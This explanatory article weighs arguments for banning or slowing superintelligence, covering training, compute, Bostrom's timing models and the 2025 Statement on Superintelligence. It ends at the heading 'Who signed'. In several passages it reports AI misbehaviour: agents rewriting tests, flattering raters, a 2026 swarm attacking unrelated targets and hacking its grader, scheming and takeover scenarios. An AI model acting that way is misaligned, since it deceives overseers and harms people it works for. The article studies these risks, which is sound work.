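# Banning or slowing the development of superintelligence

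## What superintelligence is, and why some want it forbidden

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that substantially outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say they aim to. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, politicians and members of the public have argued that governments should forbid or slow its development. The main argument for a ban is that people could neither control such a system nor undo the damage if it went wrong. Some opponents of a ban accept that the danger is real but think the AI systems that will come before superintelligence matter more. Others doubt any ban would hold.

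### Levels of AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across cognitive tasks. "Human level" is a loose term, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make it measurable by comparing AI with a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and vision, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Those models are old now, but the standard is still useful because it is set at one educated person rather than everybody's pooled expertise. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) separates a weak sense of AGI, at the level of an average person, from "full" AGI, which does everything the most capable people can do and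 needs no help or oversight. One writer may therefore call a system AGI when another considers it well short of that.

The term "transformative AI" describes an AI's effects rather than its abilities. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collects four definitions. Holden Karnofsky's, from 2016, requires a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Michael Horowitz's, from 2018, adds an upper limit, so that the AI goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Early transformative AI, then, is AI that can greatly change the economy or speed up AI research while remaining well short of superintelligence. It need not be AGI, since a system that writes excellent software but retains nothing from one day to the next would fail Hendrycks and colleagues' test for AGI and could still transform an industry.

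The philosopher Nick Bostrom's classic definition of superintelligence, reproduced in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), is a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". Later definitions differ in how many tasks they cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, uses "essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin (2026) writes "most" in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. An AI that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and prose but ran a company badly might meet Hardin's definition but would fail the statement's.

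It also matters whether the AI has to beat each human or all of them working together. *Keep the Future Human* uses the stronger definition, which requires the AI to do things that no group of humans could. So does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* describes superintelligence as, at minimum, like a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In one week, they would do nearly two hundred years of thinking.

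AI in December 2026 counts as early transformative AI. Agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics and does a growing share of AI research. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Skilled people still outperform the best models at much ordinary professional work, so none of this is superintelligence yet.

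### How developers train a model, and what can go wrong

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Programmers don't write the weights, which are random when training begins. A computer runs a passage of text through the model, compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then have people rate the model's answers, or have a program check whether it succeeded at a task, and the same kind of adjustment makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights in large models at hundreds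 of billions to trillions. Engineers can read every weight and still be unable to explain why the model made a particular choice, which is why people at MIRI often say that developers grow AIs rather than design them.

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number in a training run measures the run's size. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion word fragments would then need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little more than the 4 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. One chip would need nearly five centuries to train the model, and six thousand chips would need about a month. Large training runs therefore take place in data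 centres, and people who want to limit AI often start with the chips.

Better algorithms and data also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. These gains multiply with those from chips, so ten times the computing with a method three times as efficient is equivalent to roughly thirty times the computing with the old method. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year. In December 2025, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, and colleagues put the rate at about sixfold. At the threefold rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^24 in four years; at the sixfold rate, it would get there in about two and a half. The decline is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven on its own. A rule that limits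 chips but not research therefore becomes less effective over time.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A small example is an agent that is told to make some code pass its tests and rewrites the tests instead. Misuse is different because the system does what its user wants, as when a model helps a terrorist with a pathogen. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require feelings or wishes. The chess program Stockfish has one because it steers towards winning whatever its opponent does.

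MIRI treats two ways that training can miss the intended goal as separate problems. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when human raters prefer flattering answers and the model learns to flatter. They may also reward the right thing but get a system with a different goal that happened to produce the rewarded behavior during training. Such a system can behave exactly like one that has the intended goal.

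A larger case, which Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, came in 2026. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal.

### Where the danger peaks

People who worry about misalignment disagree over which systems to fear most, and their policies follow from the answer.

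On one view, the danger peaks with early transformative AI, because that AI will do much of the work of building and checking its successors. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay written against MIRI's position, describes how this process could work. Developers first train agents to follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert about twelve months, where people can still check the results. They then ask those agents to build a system that people can trust with twenty-four-month tasks, and each new system builds the next. No system ever has to oversee one much smarter than itself. Ten thousand copies of a good researcher, running at ten times human speed, would supply a hundred thousand researcher-years of labour every year. If every step works, the resulting superintelligence will be aligned. The plan is most vulnerable at the start, when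 agents that secretly work against their developers could sabotage every later system.

In April 2025, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a plan in this spirit called "Bumpers". He doubted that anyone would fully solve alignment in time and wanted developers to focus on catching and correcting misalignment in early AGI systems. On this view, the near-term stakes are large even without superintelligence. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm more capable than the one in the 2026 incident, but no worse aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

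On the other view, strong superintelligence poses the greatest danger because humanity could not recover from a failure. Scher and colleagues expect weaker AI to bring serious trouble, including economic upheaval, wars and engineered pathogens, but think humanity would probably survive it. A misaligned superintelligence could leave nobody to correct the mistake. Engineers make today's models behave through trial and error, and MIRI argues that this method will stop working with superintelligence, when it matters most. A system with bad goals has a strong reason to act well until it has a real chance to take power, so good behaviour in tests without such a chance proves little. The first true test, called the "first critical try", therefore has to succeed. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon and forcefully.

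Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who set out MIRI's case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, object to the chain of successors on the grounds that an AI able to align a superintelligence would have to exceed humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should trust such an AI before solving alignment. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* counters that many agents that reliably do one-year research tasks might be enough, even if none is a genius. Much depends on whether such agents would be enough, and on whether AIs that obey in work people can check would also obey in work people can't check. The 2026 incident is evidence against assuming that the first link in the chain is already trustworthy. But people survived that failure and could study it, and the gradual approach depends on such evidence.

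The two views are closer than their slogans suggest. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the book's website, points out that the catastrophe in the book's own fictional scenario comes from AIs not far beyond human level. The danger it describes is reaching a point of no return, and it leaves open how much capability that would take.

Still, the views lead to different policies. If no amount of practice on weaker systems can make superintelligence safe, then a developer's care doesn't change the outcome, and the only option is not to build it. MIRI wants a ban that lasts at least until there is a scientific consensus that humanity can build superintelligence and survive. Nobody can say in advance which training run would produce it, so on this reasoning the ban has to start well before that point and also stop some systems that are not superintelligent. Scher and colleagues, for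 example, would halt progress before anyone creates an AGI able to automate AI research.

If the danger instead peaks with the next few generations, those systems are both the threat and the best ones to study to learn how to deal with it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the alignment of such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first, and his belief that safe development is possible.

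Scher and colleagues observe that someone who doubts the whole argument about misalignment might still want a halt to prevent mass unemployment or the misuse of powerful AI.

### Four kinds of proposal

A prohibition forbids anyone from building a certain kind of system, permanently or until stated conditions are met. An international treaty commits several states to the same prohibition or limit and gives each a way to check on the others. A compute cap is a legal limit on the total FLOP a developer may use to train one model. A pause, or moratorium, halts a kind of AI development for a fixed time or until some condition is met, while pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it.

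### From the pause letter to autumn 2026

In March 2023 more than a thousand technology executives and researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes the letter at length. Later in 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025. On 22 October scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. In November MIRI released its draft agreement between states.

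In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders drafted the moratorium bill, which would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passes safety and labour laws. On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace, and within two days the heads of some other large AI companies had joined him (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). The same month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright, and the White House issued an AI safety accord with the companies. On 30 November Amodei proposed a law with speed limits on AI that builds AI. Two days later, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that OpenAI now also wanted to pace AI development.

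## The argument from the danger of superintelligence to a ban

*March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This leaves room for people to build one safely later, with better methods. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement (2026) is a little more guarded and calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome".

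It takes several steps to get from that thesis to a ban, and opponents of a ban reject different ones. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A misaligned superintelligence would be a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.
2. Methods for aligning AI are not on course to be ready in time.
3. Nobody can tell in advance at which scale of training the danger begins.
4. One developer anywhere is enough to cause the catastrophe.
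5. The expected harm of going ahead exceeds the cost of waiting.

Governments should therefore forbid superintelligence everywhere, along with the systems that lead directly to it, until the methods are ready.

### Whether humanity could recover

Scher and colleagues describe two ways a misaligned superintelligence could end humanity. It might kill people on purpose, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI. Or it might pursue goals that don't include human survival and kill people as a side effect.

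The best reply is that AI systems will fail, but no single failure would be final. Adrià Garriga-Alonso makes this argument in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). He is a researcher who left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that a new model needs a great deal of capital, that it improves fairly slowly during training, and that progress so far has been very smooth. He concludes that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it.

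That fits the record so far, including the swarm incident of 2026, but it is less reassuring once AI does the AI research. Scher and colleagues think such AI could produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years, leaving little time to study one failure before the next. The need for capital also constrains a leading company that already owns the chips less than it constrains newcomers.

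A narrower objection is that losing control differs from dying. One commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* finds the case for an AI takeover about 95% convincing if superintelligence comes soon, but gives only a 10–30% chance that a takeover would kill everyone. Otherwise, people would survive with a trivial share of the future and no way to get more. The commenter doubts that this difference should affect the decision. It hardly affects this premise, because permanent disempowerment is also irreversible, though it does matter to anyone who measures the harm in deaths.

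### Whether alignment will be ready

The book's case for pessimism starts from the gap between training and use. Developers train AI agents on tasks that people can grade, in settings where the agents can't cause a disaster. A superintelligence would have options that no training task offered. For example, it might be able to replace its users with puppets that praise its work, and developers can't have rewarded or punished that choice in training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most of the goals an AI could end up with are incompatible with human survival. They compare the problem to people inventing condoms even though evolution selected them for having children.

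*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that the comparison with evolution gives reason for optimism. Most people still want children of their own, so what evolution selected for has carried over fairly well to a world it never prepared them for. Language models also generalize well beyond their training. For example, models that learned to follow instructions only on questions in English then followed them in programming and in other languages. The book compares its forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt, but the essay holds that the same arguments fit any probability of takeover between 10% and 90%.

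Scher and colleagues rely more on how today's models behave. Users can still craft inputs that bypass a model's restrictions, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts. If companies can't solve these easier problems, they are unlikely to solve the harder ones on a deadline.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether an AI could ever learn human values. Transformer reports that today's models learn to understand them well from human text. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, says that basic methods for using AI to oversee AI have worked better than he expected, but he expects much to break down once models are far beyond human level. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode". Both men have reason to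 be hopeful about their own field, so their caution carries some weight.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Scher and colleagues collected the older estimates below, and Transformer collected the newer ones. The first estimate listed comes from MIRI itself.

| Who | Estimate | What it is an estimate of |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Above 90% | Human extinction, unless governments step in soon and forcefully |
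| Researchers at top AI conferences, 2023 survey | 38% of them gave at least 10% | An "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher, 2023 | 20% | AI turning out catastrophically |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% (earlier 10–25%) | Things going "really, really badly" |
| David Dalrymple, UK research funder ARIA, January 2026 | 5–8%, down from 40–50% | Extinction caused by AI, with no further progress on alignment |
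| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | 7% | Existential risk from misalignment, given political will and heavy investment in safety |

These estimates rest on different assumptions. Greenblatt's is for a world that tries hard, and Dalrymple's is for one in which alignment research stops. All the estimates are judgements with no track record. Dalrymple's fell by a factor of more than five, which is a reason to treat any such number as uncertain. Still, someone who doubts MIRI's 90% could accept the argument, because even a 5% chance of extinction from AI would exceed some estimates of the combined threat from nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics.

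### Having AI do the alignment research

AI might be able to finish the research if people can't do so in time. OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, pursued this approach, and it is a main focus of alignment work at Anthropic. *Situational Awareness* (2024), in its chapter on superalignment, grants that current techniques won't work on superhuman systems but is optimistic that researchers will muddle through. Scher and colleagues allow that the plan might succeed if companies acted with far more caution than they do, but they call it an irresponsible gamble and raise two objections.

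One objection, which Yudkowsky and Soares also make, is that an AI safe enough to use may be too weak to help. Supporters of the plan rely on the chain of successors, which starts with agents that people can trust with one-year research tasks. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests two ways for weaker AIs to supervise a stronger one. Many agents that can each handle a twelve-month task could together grade one agent's work on a twenty-four-month task. Or the weaker agents could write hard forecasting questions about past events, withhold the answers, and grade the stronger agent's forecasts.

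A commenter objects that the losses compound. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, it has an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and about a 50% chance of surviving thirty-four. Ten steps is a plausible number, since ten doublings would take the agents from one-year tasks to thousand-year tasks. The essay argues that each generation also puts more work into overseeing the next, so the risk per step need not grow. Nobody has yet run such a chain long enough to test this.

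There may also be too little time for AI to help with alignment. Lermen points out in *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* (2025) that AI went from weak to superhuman play at Go within days or hours by playing against itself. If general AI improved even remotely as fast, there might never be a period in which it could help. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* counters that one year of automated research might be worth more than ten years of human research, and that the AIs could help arrange a short pause.

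MIRI's other objection is that the early AGIs may be misaligned, and that nobody could be confident otherwise. The essay asks why an agent that follows instructions on one-year research tasks in training would stop doing so on very similar tasks afterwards. It would have to be scheming, which means behaving well only while it expects people to check. Whether early AGIs would scheme is an open question, as the essay acknowledges, but a plan that depends on them not scheming needs stronger evidence that they won't.

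Even an honest AI might do poor alignment research without anyone noticing. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith favours using AI labour on the problem and examines how it could fail. People can check much of the work with experiments and proofs, but these don't help much with some alignment research that is closer to philosophy. A commenter on the paper argues that if an AI says a paper is missing something important, a reader can usually confirm it, but can't confirm that nothing is missing when the AI says the paper is fine. Carlsmith replies that every science has this difficulty, and that companies will want to solve it for commercial reasons.

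That helps less if companies can first automate the work of making AI more capable. They may be able to, because capability has rough measures such as revenue, and a company whose new model disappoints can try again. Carlsmith accepts that capabilities research may well be easier to automate than alignment research, and wants restraint on capabilities whether or not the plan works. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, also describes a possible role for AI agents but warns against underestimating the difficulty.

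So the plan weakens the premise that alignment won't be ready, but doesn't refute it. The plan also requires AI that can do good alignment research to arrive some time before AI that is too dangerous to run, and a company in a race has little reason to leave time between the two.

### Why the stopping point is so low

Developers can roughly forecast how much computing a training run will use, but they can't reliably forecast what the resulting model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues conclude that any limit should be conservative, because people would lose some benefits if it were too low but could lose everything if it were too high.

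This alone might put the limit somewhat below superintelligence. AI that can automate AI research pushes it much lower. If governments capped training runs but allowed such an AI to exist, it could search for algorithms that need fewer chips to reach the same capability, until a permitted training run could produce superintelligence. To prevent this, governments would have to control how people run AI models as well as how they train them, which is more intrusive and harder to check. To avoid needing those controls, they would have to halt training before anyone produces an AI that can do most AI research. Such an AI need not be superintelligent, or even an AGI in every respect. Scher and colleagues therefore arrive at a training limit below the size of some models that already existed in 2025.

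In that year, the forecasters they cite gave median dates between 2028 and 2033 for the automation of AI research. AI now does a growing share of that research, so on this reasoning little or no room is left.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives the strongest reason to stop later. He argues that researchers who work on safety before AGI exists are studying the wrong systems. Once AGI exists, they can test it, adjust it and perhaps use it in their research, so he expects a burst of progress on safety then. He adds that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. Garriga-Alonso's observation that AI progress has been smooth also supports Bostrom's case, since smooth progress would give developers warning.

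An average rate of progress can hide sudden jumps, though. The transformer was one, and Scher and colleagues fear that another could come with little notice. Bostrom's plan also requires a developer to hold an AGI safely while studying it. If early AGIs are already dangerous to keep, a mistake would do the most harm during the period when research is most useful.

### Why one developer is enough

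A superintelligence that escaped control in one country would endanger all the others. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Companies stay in the race for the same reason. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI and has called AI a fundamental risk to civilization, has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him.

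Scher and colleagues doubt that defences elsewhere would contain a rogue system, as someone resisting the premise might hope. Some attacks are much cheaper than the defence against them, and biological weapons may be an example. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in computer security, attackers could have the advantage for a while.

Another response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that "anyone" currently means only the few developers who can afford thousands of specialised chips. Fewer developers therefore pose the danger than the title suggests, which also makes a ban easier to enforce. Better algorithms would eventually let more developers build superintelligence.

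The premise that a single developer could cause a catastrophe is also a problem for some supporters of a ban, because it makes the argument much stronger for a worldwide ban than for a first step by one country. A national ban would mostly delay the danger until foreign rivals caught up. Bostrom warns that it might also move the work to less scrupulous developers.

### What a year of waiting costs

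Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They note that the nuclear industry, among others, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction comes to 820 million expected deaths.

But waiting may also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence, if it went well, would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, and count only people now alive. A year's delay would then mean 60 million deaths out of 8.2 billion people, or 0.73%. The delay would save lives on balance only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 10% would need a year of safety research to bring it below about 9.3%.

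The reduction in risk needed to justify a halt is modest for one year but large for longer periods. A five-year halt would lose about 300 million lives, so it would have to reduce the risk by 3.7 percentage points. A twenty-year halt would lose 1.2 billion lives and have to reduce the risk by nearly 15 points, which is impossible if the risk is only 10%. On this count, a person who puts the risk at 10% can't justify a halt of more than about fourteen years, even if it removed the danger completely. MIRI is prepared for a halt lasting decades. Its own estimate of the risk is high enough to support that, but the claim that a 10% risk is unacceptable is not enough by itself.

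The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions, and most changes to them favour waiting. If superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay halves. The required reduction also shrinks as the risk rises. At a 90% risk, nine in ten of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so a year's delay has to lower the risk by only about 0.07 percentage points.

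### Bostrom's model of the best time

Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make the risk from superintelligence known, counts years of life instead of deaths. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die without it, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. He deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation.

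The simplest version compares launching now with never launching. An average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching gives a higher life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

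A fuller version allows for delay. People die at a constant rate until the launch, while safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The best waiting times depend on the risk at the start and the speed of the research:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
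| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is worthwhile when the starting risk is high and research moves at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, waiting soon becomes unnecessary.

By this calculation, the best time to launch for the people alive today is when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after it and *s* is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%.

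That result depends heavily on the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate. With 40 years of life expectancy, this means that 2.5% of people die every year. The real figure is about 0.7%, because most people now alive will die decades from now. Using the real death rate in the same rule lowers the risk at which to launch from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait becomes roughly ten years instead of eight months, even allowing for the population growing older in the meantime. Bostrom's case for short delays is therefore much weaker than his more general point that waiting has a downside.

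The best time to launch also depends on other assumptions. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table shows no wait, but the best wait becomes 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching at once is again best. People who are old or seriously ill have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and healthy.

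Bostrom then accounts for the burst of safety progress he expects once AGI exists. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. After that, it cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the next year, before slowing down again. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, a little over a year if it is 50%, and five years if it is 95%. If society could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, it would often do best to hurry there and pause afterwards, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

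He chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them. He also says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly made pause could do more harm than good.

### If future generations count

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects to the whole approach because many people care about what happens to humanity after their own deaths, and the model gives that no weight. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes that risk.

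In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic similarly points out that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years. Bostrom answers that governments spend far more on the people they govern now. He argues that his model describes their behavior roughly, but better than a model of equal concern for everyone who might ever live. He is probably right about budgets, but it doesn't follow that voters or governments would be indifferent to extinction so long as everyone now alive did well.

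If future people count as much as people alive today, the deaths in one year matter much less than the survival of humanity. The main downside of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as a war or an engineered pathogen, destroys humanity first. Binder, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), weighs this danger against the danger from AI. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than that year's risk of extinction from everything else.

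Suppose other dangers have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait is then about 29 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1%. For the same case, the first version of Bostrom's model gives a wait of eight months and a risk of 19%. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best on this view if they make extinction less likely.

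It is still best to build superintelligence eventually. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The gamble could be rational because superintelligence might protect people from other disasters, so the more dangerous the world is without it, the shorter the best wait.

### What a ban requires and what a slower pace requires

Anyone who favours the ban MIRI wants has to accept all five premises, most of them in a strong form. If people could recover from a failure, they could regulate AI as they regulate aircraft, by learning from accidents. If alignment research will be ready in time, researchers don't need a ban to finish it. If tests will show where the danger begins, a ban could start at that point rather than well before it. If only a few developers could ever build superintelligence, an agreement among their governments would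 be enough. Supporting a halt of several decades also requires either a high estimate of the risk or real concern for future generations. Even together, the five premises don't show that a ban would work.

The case for slowing down requires much weaker assumptions than the case for a ban. The risk must be substantial, and another year or two of research must reduce it by enough to outweigh the harm of the delay. For someone who counts only people now alive and starts from a 10% risk, research would have to reduce the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points a year. Believing this requires some optimism about research, such as Greenblatt's view that the risk depends a great deal on how hard people try. Someone who expects alignment research to make no progress has no reason to delay for a little more of it, and is left to choose between a very long ban and going ahead.

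Competition also limits how much a developer can slow down on its own. Once it has used up its lead over its rivals, it needs their agreement to continue at a slower pace.

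## The public statements of 2025 and the support behind them

In autumn 2025, two public appeals took the case for limits on AI well beyond AI safety researchers. In September, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on things AI must never do. A month later, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on building superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the second appeal on 22 October. Its single sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The sentence contains no argument, but a short introduction by the institute lists worries that range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. People can therefore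 sign because they fear for their jobs or their freedom, without accepting the premises about misalignment that MIRI's case for a ban depends on.

### What the statement would forbid

The statement covers development as well as release. Bloomberg described the demand as a ban until the technology can be "deployed safely". That wording is weaker because it would let a company build a superintelligence and keep it in the laboratory, and the company might not be able to contain a misaligned system there.

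The statement doesn't specify at what point ordinary AI research becomes the development of superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, disagrees in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He takes it to forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly leading to superintelligence. He points out that Krishnan doesn't expect even AGI any time soon. If Krishnan is right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI companies for years.

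That reply works only if the ban starts close to superintelligence. MIRI's draft agreement would stop training runs well before that point, and Krishnan's label fits that version much better. Either version would carry out the same sentence, so a signature doesn't show how much AI development the signatory wants to stop.

### Who would decide when to lift the ban

Both conditions must be met before the ban is lifted, but governments could keep it even then. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition has been met.

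The scientific condition requires agreement that development *will* be safe. Proof that someone could build a safe superintelligence wouldn't be enough, since scientists would also have to expect companies to use the safe method. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate published by Shapira, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who was president of the Future of Life Institute when it published the statement, suggested that independent experts be the judges. They would have no money at stake and would weigh the benefits and harms, as experts do for new medicines, and the company would have to prove its case. He also pointed to nuclear power, where a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

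Engineers can do that calculation for a reactor because they know much about how its parts fail. They have no comparable knowledge of an AI model whose weights they can't interpret. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Consensus is far away by either standard. Published estimates of the danger range from about 5% to over 90%, and no regulator would license a reactor with even a 5% chance of a catastrophe.

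The statement also doesn't specify which country's public has to agree, how large a majority is needed, or whether a poll could replace a vote. One reader of Mowshowitz's article asked whether any technology had ever met such a condition, given the moral panics over everything from the printing press to mobile phones, and predicted that the ban would last more or less forever.

The poll that the institute released with the statement gives some reason to doubt that prediction. It found that 64% of American adults opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, but only 30% wanted nobody ever to develop it. The other 34% would accept it once somebody had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, and a further 16% accepted it already. If a demonstration of safety convinced the 34%, half of American adults would accept development, even without any of those who were undecided. Public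 consent therefore depends heavily on the scientific condition.

The ban is written as temporary, but whether it would ever end depends on whether researchers could gather evidence that superintelligence is safe while the ban was in force. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued in the debate that they couldn't, because they have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence, in a constrained setting, to learn whether it is safe. He argued that a ban covering those parts would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence, and that exempting one approved group would give it a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

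People who think that the results of experiments on weaker AI apply to superintelligence can answer Ball that those experiments could continue under the ban. MIRI doubts that the results apply well enough. Anyone who shares that doubt needs a much deeper theory of how AI works before lifting the ban, which helps explain why MIRI is prepared to wait for decades.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, rejects the word "ban". In Hardin's press release, he calls it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". Many safety laws work this way, forbidding a product until its maker shows it is safe. But as long as nobody knows how to make the product safe, such a requirement has the same effect as a ban.

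Ball told his critics that he would have stayed silent if the statement had opposed superintelligence forever. The "until proven safe" part worried him because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, had assumed that its drafters included the conditions to win over people like Ball.

### Who signed

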